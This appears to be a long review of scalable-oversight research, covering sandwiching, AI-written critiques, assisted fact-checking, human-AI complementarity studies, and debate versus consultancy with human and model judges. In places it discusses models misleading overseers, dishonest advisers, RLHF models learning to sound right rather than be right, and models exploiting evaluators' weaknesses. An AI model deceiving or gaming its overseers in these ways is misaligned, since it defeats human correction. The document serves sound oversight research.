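To find out why, the researchers asked experts in each field to judge which questions in the guidance for the 12 wrong answers would probably lead a non-expert's research in a helpful direction. On average, only 39% would, and even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% would. Every wrong answer had at least one useful question, but a non-expert could not tell which questions were useful, and many would have taken a long time to research properly.

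### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, which was reasonable. They became more confident still after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they noticed some signs of error, but these rarely outweighed everything that seemed to support the answer.

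Participants also wrote short summaries of their reasoning. They often said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted GPT-4, and they counted this in its favour. One participant wrote of a question GPT-4 had got wrong, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Psychologists distinguish two biases that could be involved here. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, because people did look for evidence and became more convinced. They suspect that people treated support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its final answer. A long answer about surgery can be right about the anatomy and the symptoms and still recommend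 the wrong operation, so people would often have been able to find plenty of support for its other claims.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Finding nothing against an answer is a good reason to trust it more if the search would probably have turned up any mistake. Participants may have weighed the evidence fairly but overestimated how good their search was. Telling these explanations apart would take a third group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

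One common remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to their own view before they see the model's answer. Recchia's participants did this on every question in both experiments, but it was not enough to prevent over-reliance, perhaps because someone who starts out at roughly fifty-fifty has no real view to defend. Hiding the model's answer altogether may not work either. Recchia and colleagues point out that people often have a good idea of what a model would say, and that this could influence them in the same way.

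### Critiques written by a model

The guidance told people where to look, but they still had to find any flaws themselves. A model can also name the flaw outright. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), before anyone had run a sandwiching experiment. They trained models to write critiques of short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The researchers hoped that checking a criticism would be easier than coming up with one.

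People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they had critiques from the model. Saunders and colleagues also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and the critiques helped others find the intended flaw 50% more often.

Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model. The number of model critiques they used was about equal to the number of flaws unassisted people found. If the total was only 50% higher with assistance, assisted people must have found roughly half as many flaws themselves as unassisted people did. This may be harmless, because the model had often already pointed out the obvious flaws. But people may also have searched less carefully once they had a list.

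These results are counts of flaws, so they don't show whether people with critiques judged the summaries better than the model would have done alone. The task was also easier for the overseers than Recchia's, because they could check a critique against the text in front of them. A layperson who reads a critique of an argument about evidence law may be no better able to judge the critique than the argument.

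McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to computer code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*. According to Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, their model, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. By the standard of gain over deference, the critiques had made people more accurate without giving anyone a reason to keep them in the loop. (There may be other reasons. The DeepMind researchers argue, for example, that a model in training would find it harder to exploit the weaknesses of a person and an AI together than those of either one.)

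### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* also describes a large experiment on which parts of a model's output help people check facts. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's model, was accurate. The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right on 75.1%.

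The AI rater was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, with an accuracy of about 60%. People alone got 69.3% of these right. The researchers gave different groups different parts of the AI's output and compared their results:

- People who saw only the search results and quotations got 73.3% right. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.
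- People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, reaching 84 to 86%. They did worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.
- People who saw two versions of the full output, arguing for opposite verdicts, did about as well as people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and used a majority vote of people who had the quotations for the other 280. This combination reached 91.3%, which was 3.6 percentage points higher than accepting the AI's verdict every time.

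The gain came from sentences that people already judged more accurately than the AI without help. The result is therefore useful for fact-checking today, but it is weaker evidence about overseeing a model that is better than its overseers. In a later round, people from the same pool had become more practised and scored 82.7% on the full set without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

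### Two broader tests from 2026

Fact-checking is only one task, and newer models make fewer mistakes for people to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested over 420 laypeople and GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts and possible deception. The model scored 68.9%, and a majority vote of the people scored 49.9%. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident.

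This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model. Xu and colleagues describe this as surpassing the model, but on 122 questions the difference is less than one question. Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

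Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This failed on conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The method therefore depends on the model identifying what the overseer needs to find out.

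*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled real oversight tasks, such as spotting lies or judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order and without being told which one the model preferred. Others worked through subtasks with Gemini, which had usually already filled in suggested answers.

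Neither form of help changed overall accuracy by more than two points, but raters with help did worse on questions the models got wrong and better on questions they got right. Without help, a majority vote of three raters was right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, this fell to 20.6%. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. Raters with help therefore spoiled fewer right answers (a lower *s*) but also corrected fewer wrong ones (a lower *c*).

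Random ordering did not prevent this, including in the cases that an overseer most needs to catch. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

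Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. On two of the eight datasets, the models had web search when tested alone but not when assisting people. This could explain part of why assisted people scored below the model alone, especially on factual questions.

### When people with help beat the model

The table below compares the studies that measured accuracy. The figures from *Human-AI Complementarity* and from Xu and colleagues cover only the questions the model was least confident about.

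| Study and form of help | People alone (%) | Model alone (%) | People with help (%) | Gain over deference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias*, chat only | 55 | 75 | 69 | −6 |
| *Confirmation bias*, chat and two arguments | 55 | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| *Confirmation bias*, web research | not reported | 75 | 74 | −1 |
| *Confirmation bias*, web research and guidance | not reported | 75 | 73 | −2 |
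| *Human-AI Complementarity*, quotations only | 69.3 | 60.5 | 73.3 | +12.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, two suggested answers | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 | +0.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, three suggested answers | 62.5 | 65.3 | 61.7 | −3.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 62.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | +1.1 |

The only large gain is in the row where people were already better than the model. This fits a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *Confirmation bias* summarises it as finding that people and AI together usually did better than either alone only when the person was the stronger of the two. Working together also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it when people were creating something. The overseer in a sandwiching experiment is weaker than the model and has to decide whether to accept its answer, so both patterns suggest that the pair is less likely to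 do better than the model alone.

The meta-analysis covers experiments from 2020 to 2023. It shows an overall disadvantage for joint work, but not in the experiments from the last two years of that period. It is better evidence that help from an AI often fails to produce a gain than that it must fail. Still, the newer experiments in the table give little reason to expect a gain by default.

Routing questions to people or the AI according to confidence worked for the DeepMind researchers but added little in the two newer studies. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the model this way, too little for their study to detect reliably. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures, and even the best routing rule for each combination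 averaged 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Using the raters' answers on those questions and Sonnet's on the rest would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but nobody knew which questions those were.

### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

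Accuracy can also make oversight look better than it is. With only two options, someone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right, whatever their reason. Recchia and colleagues had to read 72 conversations to find the 40 in which people seemed to have learned something from questioning the model.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) is a group of datasets that offers a more systematic way to check. It contains long worked answers to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Some answers are correct and others contain a mistake. For most of the flawed ones, experts have recorded where the mistake is or what is wrong. Researchers can therefore score an overseer separately on telling flawed answers from correct ones and on identifying the mistake that the experts found.

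So far, the researchers have used the datasets mainly to test models, and models that do equally well on one score can differ on the other. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling which answers were flawed, but worse at saying what the flaw was. Results from Saunders and colleagues in 2022 similarly suggested that models could detect flaws they did not describe.

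A sandwiching experiment that scored whether people named the actual flaw, as well as whether they rejected the answer, would show whether a method of oversight helps people understand mistakes or only makes them more suspicious. If people with critiques rejected more flawed answers but named the wrong flaws, the improvement might disappear on harder questions or with a more persuasive model. Their judgments would also be a poor basis for training, since the model would learn to avoid whatever made people suspicious and could keep making the actual mistake.

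This kind of scoring has its own problems. Experts or models planted many of the flaws, and a deceptive model might produce different ones. A Claude model judges whether two descriptions refer to the same mistake, and it may be biased toward certain styles of explanation. Experts also disagree about what the mistake is. In the hardest set, the arguments reach the right verdict on a computer program but give the wrong reasons. The best model identified the recorded problem in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers in only 26%.

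## Human judges deciding between two arguing advisers

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Each adviser can point out flaws in the other's answer, whereas someone checking a single answer has to find its flaws alone or rely on the model that wrote it to point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Most experiments with human judges leave out the training and test only whether non-experts choose the right answer more often when they hear both sides.

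### How a debate works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran written debates in five steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and says how likely each seems.
2. Each debater gets one of the answers at random. Both write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge responds with questions or comments and new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
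4. The debaters take turns to reply, attacking each other's claims and adding evidence.
5. After each round, the judge either accepts a small penalty and asks for another round, or stops and lets the current probabilities stand as the verdict.

Debate is meant to make false claims a losing strategy. An equally well-informed opponent can expose a false claim to the judge, so an AI system that learns to win debates should learn to avoid claims its opponent can refute. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not always be true. The judge could run out of patience before the opponent finishes refuting a false argument. Or the refutation could depend on knowledge the judge doesn't have, so that the judge sees only two experts contradicting each other.

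Debate suits a sandwiching experiment because one side always has to argue for a wrong answer, even if the model would have given the right one when asked directly. The judge therefore gets misleading advice from a capable model on every question. Anthropic had trained the assistant in Bowman's experiment to be helpful, so participants saw only the mistakes it happened to make. Overseers may one day face a model that misleads them on purpose, and researchers need to test defences before such a model exists.

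### A single adviser as the baseline

To test whether the second adviser helps, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge knows this and can question the adviser. Michael and colleagues gave the single adviser twice the space per round so that judges had as much to read as in a debate.

They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model may have learned to sound right instead of being right. Real models are usually right more than half the time, however, and this affects the comparison. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer. Let *A* be the judge's accuracy on those questions and *B* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then:

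judge's accuracy = *q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *B*

Consultancy fixes *q*, the probability that the adviser argues for the right answer, at 0.5. This lowers the baseline, since people are usually less accurate when a persuasive adviser argues for the wrong answer. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself. If a model is right 90% of the time, *q* is 0.9, and a judge could score 90% by always agreeing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a March 2024 post by Fabien Roger about this variant.

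Debate therefore beats consultancy more easily than it beats open consultancy. A win over consultancy shows that two opposed advisers mislead people less than one adviser who is often wrong, but not that a developer with a mostly accurate model should hold debates instead of asking the model for its answer.

Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated these effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using a model as the judge. On harder questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after debate, 62.0% after hearing two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other, and 56.7% after consultancy. Most of debate's lead over consultancy seems to have come from the judge hearing both sides.

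### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The first tests with human judges found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took stories from QuALITY and reduced each question to two options. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for the option they were assigned, in up to 500 characters, and supported it with one to three quotations from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

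The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had the writers' quotations, and on others they had both the quotations and the two arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story.

The quotations helped the judges, but adding the arguments did not. Judges got 62.5% to 70.2% right with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding too many of them misleading.

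Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they did not respond to each other, and tested this later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers produced a counter-argument to each existing argument. The researchers also picked the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

Judges with only the story and quotations chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments chose it 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% of the time after reading the counter-arguments. Judges abstained on about 7 or 8% of questions. The differences could be due to chance, but judges were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Poorly written arguments probably don't explain this, since reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and gave higher ratings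 to those for the right answer.

### Judges who could not read the story

Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY stories but hid them from the judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. The software highlighted each verbatim quotation, so debaters could mislead by quoting selectively but could not invent quotations. On average, the debates revealed 3.5% of the story.

Human debaters stood in for future AI systems that argue well. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took part as both debaters and judges. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in the advisers' roles. They collected 413 sessions in total.

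Judges tried to earn the highest average score under this rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who assigns 50% to each answer and stops immediately scores −1. Assigning 90% to the right answer scores about −0.15, while assigning it 10% scores −3.3. The best policy is to report one's honest probability and stop once another round is unlikely to change it much.

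| Advisers | Judge accuracy (%) | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people debating | 84 | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 74 | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debating GPT-4 | 78 | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 80 | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds. Almost all the judges started close to 50%, because they couldn't guess what happens in an unfamiliar science fiction story. From the debaters' ratings of the answer key, the researchers estimated that someone who had read the story would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. Using that as expert accuracy, debate recovered (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between 50% and expert accuracy, and consultancy recovered 56%.

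In the last column, however, only the judges of human debates scored better than the −1 they could have had by declaring a tie at the start. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, which lowered judges' scores by up to about 0.2 points in a session of four rounds. Judges were also too sure of some wrong answers. Even in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

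### Why the single adviser did worse

In the consultancy experiments, people who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less successful. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, whereas its honest arguments gave them no such clear signal. They add that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar.

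A well-behaved model will argue for a wrong answer if instructed, but it may do so less skilfully than a model that is really trying to deceive. This weakens the argument that debate exposes judges to capable misleading advice. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It used less than half as many quotations as human debaters did, often repeated them, and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. The experiment found no advantage for debate with GPT-4, but the cause may be GPT-4's poor debating rather than debate itself.

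The researchers also reviewed the wrong verdicts, about two dozen in each of the human conditions. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater did not make good use of the available evidence, and in 33% the judge stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve as advisers become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, so this needs testing.

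The formula above gives a rough estimate, not in the paper, of how much of debate's 10-point lead depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. If *B* is 60% and the overall accuracy is 74%, *A* must be about 88%. With those values, an adviser who was right 86% of the time would bring judges to 84%, the same as debate, and a more accurate adviser would bring them higher. Judges would probably also trust such an adviser more, which would raise *A* and lower *B*. This suggests that debate would not have beaten open consultancy with a reliable and honest expert.

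The p-value of 0.04 also deserves some caution. It was calculated as if the sessions were independent, but only 19 people took part in them, and some sessions shared a story or even a question. The researchers also did not assign sessions to conditions at random. They added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the first debates, and the mix of participants differed between conditions.

### AI debaters that did help

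Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a clearer result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They again used stories that only the debaters could read. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Letting judges comment between rounds made little difference.

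Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the best. With model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to fewer. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they compared GPT-4 with people. The pattern may also help explain why AI debaters were useful in one study and not in the other.

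### What changed between the null and the positive results

All four studies used QuALITY, so the reason must lie in how they used it.

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | story and quotations | 72.3–74.0 | 67.7–71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | up to 5 minutes | story and quotations | 74.8 | 72.2 |
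| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | none | one adviser | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | none | question only | 60 | 88 |

More back-and-forth is probably not the main reason. Adding a round of counter-arguments had no effect in the second null study, and Khan's judges did about as well when they could not interrupt.

Access to the story seems to matter more. Judges who could search the text already got around 70% right, and because their time was limited, reading an argument left them less time to search. Michael's judges couldn't read the story, so almost everything the debaters revealed was new to them.

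The studies also made different comparisons. In the null studies, judges without arguments still saw quotations that the two sides had picked out, so the experiments measured what arguments add to evidence. The later studies measured the combined effect of arguments and evidence. Quotations alone had raised accuracy in the first null study, so they may account for much of the improvement in the later ones.

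In Michael and colleagues' experiment, single advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did combined, yet their judges still did worse, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But a single adviser picks quotations that support one answer, while debaters supply them for both. Michael and colleagues did not test a group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, which would have shown how much the arguing itself contributed.

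The participants' skill may have mattered too, since competitive debaters replaced freelance writers and also served as judges. Because so much changed at once, the studies cannot show which changes made the difference.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers will often have strong views about the subject they are judging, which is unlikely when the subject is an obscure science fiction story. Michael and colleagues listed the effect of such views among the things they had not tested. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One example was whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

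From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, asking them questions, and then answered again. No story was hidden from the judges, and much of the gap between them and the advisers came from the judges' limited knowledge of medicine. But GPT-4o also received reference sources that the judges could not read, so part of the gap was still in access to information.

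Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference, ending at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. The sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference in debate's benefit between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so it would be premature to conclude that debate helps one group more than the other.

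Consultancy did harm mainly when advisers talked judges out of correct beliefs. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued fluently for the wrong one, with citations, the judge ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of sessions. The figure was 39.5% among judges with mainstream views, even though they were broadly right about the subject.

Rahman and colleagues report the consultancy results in enough detail to apply the formula directly. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to an adviser that chose its own side, consultancy would have matched or beaten debate as long as the adviser was right at least about 70% of the time. This threshold is lower than the 86% in Michael's study, mainly because these judges were right only 70% of the time with debate.

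Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, though still not well calibrated. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. This score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges' stated confidence was barely better than this after debate and worse after consultancy.

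### Unfamiliar claims and nothing to check them against

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also removed the privileged sources, so the advisers, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, could draw only on the model's own knowledge. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Each debater wrote three contributions of up to 100 words.

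Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people started out wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. Each person judged only one debate and agreed not to look anything up.

In the supersonic example, the statements were about American policy in the 1970s. One debater pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers from 1976. The other argued that a government could not ban something that didn't functionally exist. Judges who have heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but the rest must decide which debater to believe without highlighted quotations to help them.

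Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, who read one-sided advice, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

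The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is far from reliable, since guessing gives 50%. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so the score is not clearly better than guessing. The improvement looks large partly because this group happened to start low. Its final lead over the consultancy group, 57.6% to 48.8%, could also easily be due to chance.

Two of the other experiments provide a check, because people in them also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither increase was significant by itself. Carro and colleagues do not combine the three groups, but together they include 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 moving to the right answer and 25 moving away from it. Debate did help, but the better estimate of its effect is about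 ten percentage points instead of sixteen, and people were still wrong about 40% of the time.

People who started with the wrong general belief remained the least accurate. In the main debate experiment, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing. The same was true in every other version of the experiment.

The statements themselves are a weak point. The researchers wrote them, and no specialist in the relevant fields checked them.

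### The claim that the benefit carries over

If a debate corrects a general misconception, judges should also do better on related questions that the debate never covered. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over.

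The evidence does not support that conclusion. After correction for the number of tests, the comparison of 58.4% with guessing has a p-value of 1.0. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so some of the increase may be due to the second set being easier.

Carro and colleagues also point out that people did about equally well whether the final question was the one they had seen debated or a related one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The gain being studied was only about eight points, so a study of this size could have missed a complete failure to transfer.

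### Several judges instead of one

A developer could also ask several people to judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues used answers they had already collected to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. By simple majority, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both increases).

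This was the highest accuracy that people reached in any of the experiments, but voting explains only part of the improvement. Scored individually, the same 216 people improved by 13 points after reading the debates, compared with 19 points for the groups. The groups never met and were formed by combining old answers, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result. Even with weighted votes, about a third of the verdicts were wrong.

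In one experiment, discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy. Small groups of judges talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

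## Experiments in which a weaker model plays the non-expert

Experiments with people are slow. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues spent five weeks refining the procedure with their human judges and another four collecting the final 953 judgments. Changing the instructions or the length of the debates would have meant repeating much of this work.

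In *artificial sandwiching*, a weaker model takes the non-expert's place. Once the basic set-up works, researchers can test a new oversight method in hours instead of weeks and repeat the test on thousands of questions. They also have more tasks to choose from, because they only need a task that some model cannot do alone. The weaker model must still be able to follow an argument and make a real attempt at the task.

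### Why the weaker model should often just defer

Suppose a small chat assistant oversees a larger version of the same assistant. The same company trained both to be helpful and honest, and the larger one differs only in having more knowledge. The small model would then do best to accept whatever answer the large model gives, since checking it would probably introduce more errors than it fixed. A high score would show only that the large model is good at the task.

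Human overseers face this problem too, since they often did worse than they would have by deferring to the model. But a model's aims can conflict with a person's, because its training may have rewarded something other than what the person wants. Two versions of one assistant may not have any meaningful conflict of aims, so researchers have to create one.

In debate, researchers assign one adviser the wrong answer, so a judge who always sided with the same adviser would be right only half the time. But this limits researchers to testing methods in which advisers oppose each other.

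Researchers could also have the adviser give occasional wrong answers at random. The overseer may then be able to filter out the errors by asking the same question several times, which would not work on an adviser that misled people consistently. Researchers could also warn the overseer that the adviser is untrustworthy, but if the adviser is honest, an overseer that ignores the warning will score higher than one that heeds it.

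### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Because models work quickly, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) could compare six procedures on nine tasks, using 128 questions per task and about five million calls to models. The adviser was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. The judges were three weaker models, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

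In three tasks, the advisers could read and quote from a text that the judge could not see, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five other tasks had no hidden text and covered exam questions from MMLU, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth used images that everyone could see. Every question had two possible answers.

Debate beat consultancy, with its assigned and often wrong adviser, whether or not there was a hidden text. The harder comparison was with the judge answering alone:

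| Judge | Debate against answering alone, text hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

The right-hand column matters more for oversight, because future models will differ from people in knowledge and skill, not just in what they have been allowed to read. But two of its rows are weak evidence about overseeing such models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was as capable as the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. The other two judges benefited slightly or not at all.

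Results are better when the text is hidden from the judge, but every judge did even better when it could read the text. Kenton and colleagues also point to a test in Khan's study in which judges did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Like the early experiments with people, this suggests that much of debate's success on QuALITY comes from the quotations.

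Even when a judge sees the same information as the debaters, it has to follow their reasoning. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 formal-logic debates in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that point.

The researchers also tried many variations that would have taken months with people. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did picking the most persuasive of four arguments or showing the judge six worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

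People may not respond the same way. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training of chat models prepares them to answer questions but not to judge debates. If so, some of the disappointing results may reflect the judges' training more than the method.

### Letting the adviser choose its side

Kenton and colleagues also tested setups in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In *open consultancy*, the adviser had no opponent, which they regard as close to the free chat in Bowman's 2022 experiment. In *open debate*, a second adviser had to argue for the other answer.

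The adviser chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to agree with it when it was wrong as when it was right, so they were in effect deferring to it. In open debate, they caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers.

As with checking a given answer, the second effect matters more when the adviser is usually right. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, losing one point of accuracy on those questions cancels out a gain of about five points on the rest. Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while the weaker judges did worse with debate.

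Someone who only wanted answers would therefore have had little reason to add an opponent. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate in training, where a judge that agrees with a model's mistakes would reward them and make them more common. It may be worth losing some overall accuracy to catch more of these mistakes. How much accuracy is worth losing depends on how harmful the mistakes are, which an accuracy score does not measure.

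### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, drops assigned sides. A model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model in a different role, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge, which sees the problem and the whole solution, then says whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, has the same proposer but no critic.

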